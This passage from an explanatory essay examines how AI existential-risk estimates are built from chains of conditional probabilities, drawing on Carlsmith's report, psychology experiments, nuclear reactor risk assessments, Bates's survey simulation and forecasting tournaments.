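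Lifland made a related objection in his review of Carlsmith's report. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players think about which positions would let them win. In his view, humanity is safe only once it reaches a position where nobody will deploy an AI that takes over. Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would succeed. Readers can then easily forget how many developers there may be, and that many small risks can add up to a large one, as in Bengio's example of a thousand organisations.

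Carlsmith agreed that such a stable position matters, but he thought estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too much else, such as people misusing safe AI or disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that other disasters were outside the report's scope, but answered that even someone interested only in obvious AI catastrophes has to know which positions are stable enough to prevent them. Lifland's objection is strongest for risks that continue as long as anyone can build a dangerous system. It is weaker if an early accident would lead governments to restrict all developers at once, because the risks from different developers would no longer be independent.

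Adding up routes to disaster can inflate an estimate too. If someone lists ten routes and gives each 5 percent because she is reluctant to go lower, the total is 50 percent, or about 40 percent if she treats the routes as independent and allows for overlap. People seldom publish such sums for AI. More often they say that the case for danger is "disjunctive" and leave the listener to imagine a large total, and an imagined total is harder to check than a chain.

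### Experiments on splitting a question

Psychologists have tested whether splitting a question helps, mostly with much easier questions than these. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly assigned 151 people either to estimate unfamiliar quantities directly or to estimate parts from which the experimenters could calculate the answer. The second group did better, especially on questions about which people knew little. This favours chains, since nobody knows much about human extinction. But the participants estimated quantities like sales figures, where an error in one part can cancel an error in another. In a chain, caution about every step pushes the final probability in the same direction.

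In *Divide and Conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked participants to give a best guess for each quantity and state how uncertain they were, both directly and by estimating its parts. Splitting the questions did not clearly improve accuracy or calibration.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) describes an experiment that shows how adding separate estimates can go wrong. Students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Those who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58 percent. Others judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73 percent. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32 to 53 percent when students judged accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately. Naming the parts seems to remind people of possibilities they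 had overlooked, and it also gives them more chances to guess too high.

Splitting the categories into specific causes moved one estimate towards the truth and the other away from it. Natural causes accounted for about 92 percent of deaths and unnatural causes for about 8 percent. The students already underestimated the first and overestimated the second, and listing specific causes raised both estimates. Someone who lists the ways AI could kill everyone should therefore expect a higher total than if she had asked one question, but the experiment doesn't show which total is more accurate.

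Neither result directly tests a chain of conditional probabilities about the future. Tversky and Kahneman's heart-attack experiment comes closer, since estimating a part first made students less likely to rate a combination above one of its parts, but it did not test whether their combined estimates were accurate. A proper test would have one group estimate the probabilities of many events directly and another estimate the probabilities of the steps leading to them, then compare both with the outcomes. Until someone does this on a large scale, the claim that chains usually give answers that are too low rests mainly on Silver's case, a plausible account of how people think, and the experience of people who use chains.

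### Testing a chain

A reader can look for faults in a chain even if she doesn't know the right probabilities. She can start with the last step, supposing that all the earlier ones have happened and asking how likely it would then be. The exercise is more realistic if she describes how the earlier steps came about. Someone who had tried this with Silver's chain would have had to picture Trump winning primaries and rivals dropping out, and might have hesitated to put the last step at 50 percent.

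A reader can then merge two neighbouring steps to see whether her answer changes. Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply only a 9 percent chance that both ordinary training and better methods fail, given that someone builds the systems. If she accepted both of his 30 percents but would have given the pair 20 percent, she has probably treated the two failures as more independent than she thinks they are. Using 20 percent would raise his total to 5.8 percent. Splitting a step shouldn't change her answer either. If she gives a step 80 percent and then divides it into two equally likely parts, each part needs about 89 percent. If she would rather say 80 percent for each, the format is changing her answer.

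Building a chain for survival takes more work but can expose larger errors. The reader lists what survival requires, gives each requirement a conditional probability, and includes any ways of surviving without meeting it. If her probabilities of extinction and survival do not add up to 100 percent, the gap is the amount she still has to resolve.

Finally, she should ask what the chain leaves out and whether its author has counted it elsewhere. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 percent covers only misaligned AI. As Harms notes, Bentham's Bulldog gives another 8 percent to people using an obedient AI for some horrific act. That is about three times the risk he calculated with the chain.

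## Reactor accidents, where chains could be checked against the record

Nuclear engineers estimated risks from chains of uncertain steps long before anyone did so for AI, and one of their estimates has since been tested against decades of accidents. Meltdowns are rare, but the failures of pumps, valves and power supplies that lead to them happen often enough to count, while no comparable records exist for AI.

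In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission lacked the data to calculate the probability of a major reactor accident, so it polled experts. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the accident they considered, in which a reactor loses its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building fail. Such an accident could have killed 3,400 people. The commission put its probability at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

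In October 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, completed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which used a chain of uncertain steps instead of the poll. The team put the probability of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. They thought this was right to within a factor of five, a range of one in 100,000 to one in 4,000.

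### From a broken pipe to a core melt

The team used event trees. An event tree starts with a fault and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. The following example has invented numbers:

- A cooling pipe breaks, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year.
- The emergency pumps replace the lost water in 99 cases out of 100. In the other case they fail and the core melts.
- If the core melts, the containment building holds in 9 cases out of 10. In the tenth, radioactive material escapes.

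The probability of a core melt by this route is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000 per year. The probability of a melt followed by a release is a tenth of that, or one in a million per year. Engineers repeat this calculation for every initiating fault they can think of and add up the probabilities of the branches that end in a core melt, so the total is a sum of many chain estimates.

Engineers find the 1 in 100 for the emergency pumps with a fault tree, which works backwards from a system's failure to the component failures that could cause it. If either of two pumps can do the job, the system fails only when both do, so the engineers multiply the pumps' failure probabilities. If a pump stops when it loses either its motor or its power supply, they add the probabilities of the two losses and subtract the probability that both happen.

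Rasmussen's team took failure rates from reactor records where they could, and otherwise from records of similar equipment in other industries. Where neither existed, they relied on engineers' judgement.

### The Lewis review

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked seven reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to examine the study. They included both critics and defenders of it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound, because event trees and fault trees just apply logic.

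The reviewers also accepted the use of judgement. They noted that the betting odds at the start of a horse race, which are only opinions, match the results remarkably well over time. Rasmussen's team had guessed the probabilities of only some steps, mostly ones familiar to engineers, and had not directly guessed the probability of a core melt. The reviewers worried more about steps nobody had experience with, such as the bursting of the steel vessel that holds the core. Nobody has experience with most of the later steps in a chain about AI either.

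The reviewers were most impressed by what the trees showed about how much different accidents mattered relative to each other. In one type of reactor, the largest source of risk was a valve problem, which engineers had since dealt with. Small leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error mattered more than regulators had assumed, and the reviewers complained that the commission had done too little about them.

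The reviewers could not tell whether the total was too high or too low. The team had ignored operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which raised the total, but had also underestimated failures with a shared cause, which lowered it. The reviewers were sure only that the uncertainty was greater than a factor of five.

The clearest example from Lewis and colleagues concerns control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, the probability that three neighbouring rods all fail is 0.0001³, or one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, the probability is one in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two probabilities and got one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the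 mind". An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times higher.

A test at a German reactor had already shown that its whole shutdown system did not work. One such failure in 659 reactor-years implies that the system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed, or four to five times as often as the team had estimated.

People generally state ranges that are too narrow. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that when experimenters ask people for a range that is 98 percent certain to contain the true value, the value falls outside it 20 to 50 percent of the time instead of 2 percent. Rasmussen's team set its ranges by the same procedure.

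The anti-nuclear group WISE International reports that after the review, the commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. Defenders of the study disputed only part of the criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but also that its error bars were 13 times too small.

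### Four accidents

In March 1975, seven months before Rasmussen's team published its final report, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The cables of its safety systems ran close together, and Slovic and colleagues note that the fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. If each system failed independently one time in a hundred, all five would fail together one time in ten billion.

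After five and a half hours, the operators had also lost control of the valves that kept the pressure low, and the only water reaching the reactor came from a pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time, and the core did not melt.

Rasmussen's team added an appendix estimating that such a fire would lead to a core melt one time in 300. They treated the failure of the last four valves as random, although the valves had stopped working because their shared air supply ran out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just driven 250 miles on a full tank has a 15 percent chance of driving 500 miles on its next tank.

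In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, who thought the reactor had too much water, cut back the emergency supply. Slovic and colleagues attribute the operators' repeated misdiagnoses to poor training and a badly designed control room. The accident combined a disturbance in normal operation, a small leak and human error, the three things the reviewers had accused the commission of neglecting. Rasmussen's trees had therefore included the right dangers, whether or not the total calculated from them was reliable.

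Rasmussen's team concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added very little to the risk. Lewis and colleagues wrote in 1978 that they were unconvinced. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators switched off safety systems for a test, and a power surge destroyed the reactor. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the power lines and a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, causing three cores to melt.

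### Comparing the estimate with the record

By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and American ones for about 3,500 of these. The rate of core melts depends on what one counts:

| What is counted, up to March 2011 | Core melts | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Every reactor at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
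| American reactors only | 1 | 1 in 3,500 |

Analysts disagree about which of these to use. Some leave out Three Mile Island because it released little radioactivity, but a melted core is the event that Rasmussen's team estimated. Others leave out Chernobyl because its Soviet design differed greatly from the two American reactors the team had studied. They should also leave out the years that reactors like Chernobyl's ran safely. Some add partial melts at early or unusual reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Adding these three melts to the first row gives about 1 in 1,800.

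At one in 20,000, we would expect 0.7 core melts in 14,500 reactor-years. The chance of three or more would be about 4 percent, and the chance of five or more about 0.1 percent. The 0.1 percent figure treats the melts as independent, but at Fukushima one tsunami caused three of them. So the estimate was probably too low, by a factor of four if Fukushima counts once and seven if it counts three times. At the top of the team's range, one in 4,000, we would expect 3.6 core melts, which fits the record well.

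Lewis and colleagues noticed a misunderstanding that accounts for part of the gap. The team's figure was a median, so they thought the true rate was equally likely to lie above or below it. Predicting the number of accidents requires the average of the possible rates, which is higher because the range stretches further upwards than downwards. If the range covers 90 percent of the probability and the possible rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the shape the team usually assumed, the average is about 1.6 times the median, or one in 12,000. The record is then only about two and a half to four times worse than predicted.

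Ending the count just after a disaster also makes the meltdown rate look higher. By the mid-2020s, reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total with no further meltdowns, which lowers the rate to between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year. Some of this improvement may be real, since the industry changed its training and equipment after each accident.

The experts polled in 1957 did much worse than Rasmussen's team. Chernobyl and Fukushima released large amounts of radioactive material. Two such accidents in 14,500 reactor-years is more than a hundred times the one-in-a-million rate the commission had announced. The comparison favours chains, although Rasmussen's team also had 18 more years of experience to draw on.

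### Changes to the method

Engineers now estimate shared causes and operator errors explicitly. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft successor to Rasmussen's study, covering five plants. By then, experience had revealed several kinds of failure that Rasmussen's team had not fully recognised, including leaking pump seals and safety systems that depend on one another. It had also revealed new ways for operators to rescue a failing reactor. The commission cautioned readers about any estimate below one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

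Modern estimates are often far below that. EDF Energy calculated a core-damage frequency of 7.1 in ten million per year, or about one in 1.4 million, for a new British reactor design. The company repeated the calculation with different assumptions about failures with shared causes and about operators' actions, but the 7.1 figure excludes earthquakes. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, objects that such assessments assume plants follow the safety rules, although more than a thousand violations are discovered each year.

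### The missing branches

Reviewers can correct a tree only if they notice what it leaves out, and people are bad at this, as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in *Fault Trees* (1978). They showed students a fault tree of the reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how many failures in every hundred each branch would cause. One group of 93 saw six main branches and a seventh for all other problems. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees from which the experimenters had removed three of the main branches. The average answers, in percent, were:

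| Cause | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | removed |
| Starting system | 20 | removed | 36 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14 | removed | 34 |
| Engine | 8 | 12 | removed |
| Mischief | 5 | removed | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |

The share for "all other problems" should have risen to 47 percent in the first pruned tree and 61 percent in the second, to include the causes that had been removed. Instead, the students mostly assigned those failures to the remaining branches.

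Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did little better, so ignorance of cars doesn't explain this. Those who saw a pruned tree gave 22 percent to other problems, while the answers of colleagues who saw the full tree implied 44 percent. In a further study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

A chain about AI has the same weakness. Carlsmith added only one or two percentage points to his 5 percent for catastrophes outside his six premises, and the experiment suggests that such allowances tend to be too small. A longer list can also mislead, because the same researchers found that people gave a branch more weight when they saw it split in two, as in Tversky and Koehler's experiment on causes of death.

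### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Even a careful analyst may have made a mistake that she cannot see. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a reader wants is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

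Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the chance that its argument is flawed.

One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if they all checked as strictly as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They suggest estimating the chance of a flaw with another chain, multiplying the probabilities that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct.

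The smaller the calculated risk, the more this correction matters. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. For the reactor that EDF Energy analysed, a 1 percent chance that the true rate is one in 10,000 would more than double the estimate.

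The same question applies to Thorstad's estimate of a one in five million chance of an AI catastrophe. The estimate is his own credence, so it should already allow for the chance that his reasoning is wrong. If he would put the risk at 5 percent were his reasoning wrong, then to be consistent he must believe there is at most a one in 250,000 chance that it is wrong.

The correction matters much less for a stated 20 percent. With the same two values of one in a thousand, 20 percent becomes 19.98 percent. A reader may well think that an argument about AI is much more likely to be flawed than that. If she thinks there is an even chance that Bengio's formula misses something essential, her total is 10 percent plus half of whatever risk she would assume in that case. That puts it between 10 and 60 percent, so the correction can at most halve or triple the estimate.

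It is also unclear whether doubt about an analyst's argument should raise or lower her estimate. Doubt raises an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher, but if she says 20 percent, the true probability could easily be lower.

A second argument reduces the problem if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The reviewers and superforecasters who estimated probabilities for Carlsmith's premises did not supply an independent argument, because their final probabilities all omit anything his premises leave out.

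## Alex Bates's estimate with uncertainty at every step

Rasmussen's team gave a range for its reactor estimate, whereas Carlsmith's 5 percent is the product of six single numbers. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, replaced each of those numbers with a spread of survey answers. He put the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent and thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3 percent. When he instead averaged the same people's answers at each step and multiplied the averages, he got 18.7 percent. Much of the gap comes from the kind of average he used.

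Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a foundation that offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind about AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent if someone builds AGI, and regarded a move below 7 percent or above 35 percent as a major change. Open Philanthropy (2023) described its smaller contest as the successor to the fund's defunct one. The essay was one of 135 entries in Open Philanthropy's contest and won one of the two third prizes, worth $25,000. Schukraft (2023) points out in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays.

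### The survey and the simulation

Bates searched online forums for AI risk models with a probability for every step. He found Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it, so he kept Carlsmith's structure and adapted it to the fund's question. He dropped the 2070 deadline and removed the feasibility premise by asking respondents to assume that AGI had been invented. He also added the step that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task, because the fund wanted to separate loss of control from misuse.

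He recruited 42 people through three websites popular with people who worry about AI. Fourteen of them described themselves as experts, some only marginally. Their average answers, in percent, were:

| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2 | 95.1 |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8 | 75.6 |
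| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5 | 69.3 |
| The AI gets the power to do great damage | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| The damage grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Product of the six | 18.7 | 29.6 |
| Direct estimate of the total | 23.2 | 39.1 |

The experts were more worried mainly because of the fifth step. On the other steps, the two columns differ by less than seven points.

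Bates then ran a simulation 5,000 times. In each run, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions, then multiplied the six answers. A single run could therefore combine the views of six different people. About half of the products were below 3 percent, and about one in twenty was 50 percent or higher. The 1.6 percent is an average of all 5,000 products.

Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. He also checked whether the method would produce a low answer from any data. When he used Carlsmith's own probabilities and let each vary by no more than 1 percent, the result matched Carlsmith's. When he used only the experts' answers, 35 to 40 percent of the runs gave a result below 3 percent, instead of half. Merging some steps to leave four hardly changed the headline figure.

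### Why low answers dominate

A smaller chain illustrates the effect. Suppose each of three steps is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the others. Of the eight equally likely combinations, one has a product of 0.001, three have 0.009, three have 0.081 and one has 0.729. Seven of the eight products are below 10 percent, although each step's probability averages 50 percent.

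Because no probability can exceed 1, a high value at one step can't cancel out a low value at another. If one step has a probability of 0.1, the product can't be higher than 0.1, however likely the other steps are. Bates thinks people overlook this and expect a 90 percent at one step to make up for a 10 percent at another.

The average of the eight products depends on the method used. The mean is 12.5 percent, the median is 4.5 percent, and the geometric mean, which is the eighth root of all eight multiplied together, is 2.7 percent.

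Bates used a variant, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Converting the geometric mean of the eight products' odds back into a probability gives 3.2 percent.

A few very confident respondents can move the estimate a long way. Ten of the 42 survey respondents gave at least one answer below 10 percent. The simulation mixes everyone's answers, so these low figures appear in a larger share of the runs, at least about 37 percent. The geometric mean of odds is also very sensitive to tiny products. When a reader asked how much the result depended on extreme answers, Bates trimmed them, and the headline estimate rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent.

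### Which average a decision needs

If there were 8,000 planets, a thousand for each of the eight combinations, we would expect one catastrophe on the thousand safest, where the risk is 0.1 percent. We would expect 27 on the 3,000 planets at 0.9 percent, 243 on the 3,000 at 8.1 percent, and 729 on the thousand at 72.9 percent. The total is 1,000 catastrophes, or one for every eight planets. A person who lives on one of these planets but doesn't know which should put her risk at 12.5 percent, the mean. An insurer who based premiums on 3.2 percent would collect too little to cover its claims.

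Several readers made this objection to Bates's essay. The mean of his 5,000 products was about 9.7 percent, six times his headline figure of 1.6 percent and well inside the range the Future Fund did not consider a major change. His results also show that 1.6 percent is too low if the runs stand for possible worlds. One run in twenty had a risk of at least 50 percent, and those runs alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean.

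The comparison with 18.7 percent is also misleading. The step averages in the table are geometric means of odds too, and these are higher than ordinary means when most answers are high and a few are low. The products are mostly close to zero, so the same kind of average is lower than their ordinary mean. Bates admitted to a reader that he had changed how he calculated halfway through the table. When he multiplied the ordinary means of the answers to each question, he got 9.74 percent, almost the same as the mean of the simulation.

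When the steps vary independently, the mean of the products always equals the product of the means. In the small example, both are 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. So uncertainty about each step does not by itself lower the mean.

Averages can mislead in the problem that Sandberg and his colleagues studied, because the mean number of civilisations is not the probability of finding any. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the galaxy contains ten billion civilisations or only ours. The mean number of others would be five billion, but there would be an even chance that we are alone, so an empty sky would be no surprise. The mean of several possible risks, however, is itself the probability to use in a decision. If a coin toss decided whether the risk from AI is 3 or 33 percent, the probability of catastrophe would be 18 percent.

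### The case for pooling with odds

Bates used the geometric mean of odds because an ordinary mean of probabilities hardly distinguishes an expert who says 99 percent from one who says 99.99 percent, although the second thinks failure is a hundred times less likely. Their odds differ by a factor of about a hundred, and the geometric mean reflects that difference.

The method has another advantage when several people forecast the same event. If they all learn something that triples each person's odds, their pooled odds also triple, so they get the same result whether they combine their forecasts before or after updating on the news. An ordinary mean of probabilities lacks this property. One defender of the method cited two large comparisons in which it beat both the mean and the median, but recommended the ordinary mean for combining models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions.

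The choice therefore depends on why the estimates differ. A reader of the essay imagined two respondents who deserve equal trust, one of whom gives every step 10 percent and the other 99 percent, for totals of one in a million and 94 percent. The mean of the two totals is 47 percent, and the geometric mean of odds is 0.4 percent. If one respondent has understood AI and the other has not, but nobody can tell which, 47 percent is right. If each has some evidence that the other lacks, a figure between their totals is reasonable, and the geometric mean of odds is one way to get it.

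Bates preferred 0.4 percent in this example because the mean would be nearly the same if the optimist had said one in a hundred instead of one in a million. This is a poor objection to using the mean for decisions, because the optimist's total gets half the weight, so the change would add only half a percentage point to the chance of disaster.

He replied more broadly that no single average should matter much. He only weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds, accepted that there was a reasonable case for the ordinary mean, and considered the spread of results more important than either. He compared a planner who relies on the average to a shop that orders trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number per customer. This is a fair warning about planning, but it does not justify the 1.6 percent, because the fund had asked for probabilities at which a person would be willing to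 bet, and the mean is the right summary for a bet.

### When the steps rise and fall together

The mean of 12.5 percent in the small example requires the three steps to vary independently. If all three always take the same value, the product is either 0.001 or 0.729, with equal probability. The averages, in percent, are then:

| | Steps vary independently | Steps always equal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.5 | 36.5 |
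| Median | 4.5 | 36.5 |
| Geometric mean | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2 | 4.9 |

The mean almost triples, although no single step has become more likely, because all three steps are now at 0.9 half the time instead of one time in eight. The geometric mean stays the same, so anyone who looked only at that figure would miss the change. Steps can also move in opposite directions, for example if early damage leads governments to prepare better defences. If one of two steps is at 0.1 whenever the other is at 0.9, the product is always 9 percent, compared with a mean of 25 percent when the two steps are independent.

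Bates called his method "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. He drew each answer from a random respondent, which broke any link between one person's answers, and Carlsmith's reviewers had already shown that high answers can go together. A reader suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers instead. This raised the mean from about 9.7 to 17.3 percent, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6 to 2.3 percent. Skipped questions account for a little of the difference.

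Bates took this to mean that mixing the answers might have roughly halved his result. He did not think that serious, given uncertainty that covers a factor of ten or more. But a factor of two matters to a funder deciding whether the risk is nearer to 10 or to 17 percent. Bates also tested the correlations between the steps and found that most of the clear ones involved the difficulty of alignment.

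Whether to keep the links depends on where they come from, which was also unclear in the case of Carlsmith's reviewers. Mixing removes some of the bias of a respondent who is pessimistic about every step, but it also removes real connections. In Bates's example, if AI turns out to be a detailed copy of a human brain, that changes both when it is invented and how hard it is to align. The survey had no question about respondents' reasons, so its results don't show whether a link reflects bias or a real connection.

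Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, reaches a similar conclusion about a different model, in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. Someone with no idea whether each layer will hold might treat the layers as independent and get a low probability of doom. Grossi argues that the relationships between the layers make the probability higher. The paper comments on another paper and doesn't update Bates's survey, but it supports the view that independence is a strong assumption rather than a neutral starting point.

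### Whether a probability can have a probability

Bates's main claim is that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent, rather than the 1.6 percent estimate itself. It is hard to say what would make this claim true. If a woman thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent, her credence in catastrophe is 10 percent, and she would accept the same bets as someone who had said 10 percent from the start.

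The more detailed statement is still informative if the two risks depend on a fact, such as how hard alignment is. She might mean that she would say 1 percent if alignment proved easy and 19 percent if it proved hard. Her probability for each risk is then her probability that alignment is easy or hard, and researchers may be able to investigate which it is. Someone who believes in propensities could also mean that the world has a built-in risk of unknown size, like a bent coin whose chance of heads nobody has measured.

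Neither reading fits the simulation well. Its "worlds" are combinations of answers that can pair one respondent's view on alignment with another's view on disempowerment, and that pairing doesn't correspond to any fact about AI. The spread of the results measures how much respondents disagree, which can differ greatly from how uncertain they are. If all 42 had answered 50 percent to a question because each thought alignment was equally likely to be nearly trivial or nearly impossible, the simulation would have shown no spread for that step, even though every respondent thought two very different worlds were equally likely.

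Bates acknowledged part of this. He had not let respondents give a range, and some told him that a single number misrepresented their view. He thought the weakest part of his argument was inferring the distribution of the risk itself from a survey of opinions. He told a reader that almost every respondent had put the risk above 1.6 percent, though he thought they could all be wrong in the same way, as he believes most writers on alien civilisations were before 2018. But those writers had overlooked how likely an empty galaxy was given their own uncertainty, whereas the mean of his respondents' answers already allows for uncertainty about each step.

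Some of the runs below 3 percent also describe dangerous worlds. Bates was estimating only the risk from an AI that nobody controls, so a respondent who was nearly sure that somebody would order an AI to do something catastrophic had to give the third step a low probability, which lowered the product. Respondents put the chance of such an order at 37.5 percent on average, so the estimate leaves out a large risk. After readers objected, Bates changed parts of the essay to make clear that his conclusion covered only catastrophes caused by an AI that nobody controls.

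### A minority of dangerous worlds

Despite these objections, a moderate overall probability can still come mostly from a small share of very dangerous possibilities. In the example with 8,000 planets, an eighth of the planets account for almost three-quarters of the catastrophes. In Bates's simulation, the half of the runs that give probabilities below 3 percent contribute at most about 1.5 percentage points to the mean of 9.7 percent, while the most dangerous twentieth contribute at least 2.5.

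This affects what a person should do even though it doesn't change the probability. In Bates's example, someone buys a house and hears that houses in the area have a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells her that a bad electrician wired some of them, and that those houses have a 50 percent chance while the rest have 1 percent. Her own risk is still 10 percent until she learns who wired her house, so she should use that figure to decide what insurance is worth. But she now has a reason to find out, because she would rewire a dangerous house and could save money on insurance for a safe one.

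Bates draws the same lesson for AI. He wants funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and to prepare a strategy for each case. That advice is sound if the level of risk depends on facts that somebody can discover in time. But safety work is not necessarily worth less just because many of the possible worlds look safe. Imagine that a quarter of experts think alignment is easy and the rest think it hopeless. They may disagree about a fixed technical fact, or about whether careless companies will be allowed to build AGI, which people can still influence.

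According to Bates, the most useful thing to learn is whether people could stop a misaligned AI that had already gained some power. His experts and other respondents differed most on this step. It is also close to Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, for which there is hardly any direct evidence, so there is no obvious way to get an answer, as the homeowner could by phoning the electrician.

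## Two groups of forecasters at 20 percent and 0.12 percent

Bates wanted funders to find out whether the risk from AI is high or low. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 22 forecasters, who already disagreed about the risk, to look for near-term events that would change their minds. After two months, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent among the eleven who were concerned about AI and 0.12 percent among the eleven sceptics.

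### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute had found this disagreement in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute wanted to compare experts on the various dangers with superforecasters, two groups with different claims to know about humanity's future. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, competed for cash prizes and tried to persuade each other.

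Forecasting tournaments normally pay people once the outcome is known, which for extinction by 2100 would mean waiting most of a century. The organisers therefore paid most of the money for things they could judge sooner: making arguments that persuaded others, correctly predicting smaller events that might precede a disaster, and guessing what other participants would forecast.

The last of these is called reciprocal scoring. Suppose the organisers divide forecasters into two panels that can't talk to each other, and pay each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other panel's median. If that median turns out to be 2 percent, a guess of 3 percent earns more than a guess of 10 percent. A forecaster who thinks the other panel is competent and trying to be right can best predict its answer by studying the evidence herself, so she has a reason to work hard even on a question that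 nobody will settle in her lifetime.

Reciprocal scoring can't correct an error that everyone shares. If all the forecasters assume that sensible people say less than 1 percent, they can all guess less than 1 percent and be paid, even if each privately believes 5 percent. The method also doesn't reward a forecaster for knowing something the other panel doesn't. In the tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. That would cost them money under reciprocal scoring, but it doesn't show they were wrong about AI.

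The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. For an AI catastrophe, which they defined as the death of more than a tenth of the population within five years, the median was 12 percent among experts and 2.13 percent among superforecasters. Neither group had moved much towards the other after months of argument.

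### Scott Alexander's doubts

Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33 percent, asked on his blog Astral Codex Ten whether he could dismiss the result. He considered whether the prize money had pushed the forecasts down, since nobody can collect a prize after extinction, but rejected this because most of the prizes were for other things. The participants also knew that survival until 2100 would hardly show whether 3 percent or 0.4 percent had been the better forecast, so they had little to gain from misreporting their forecasts.

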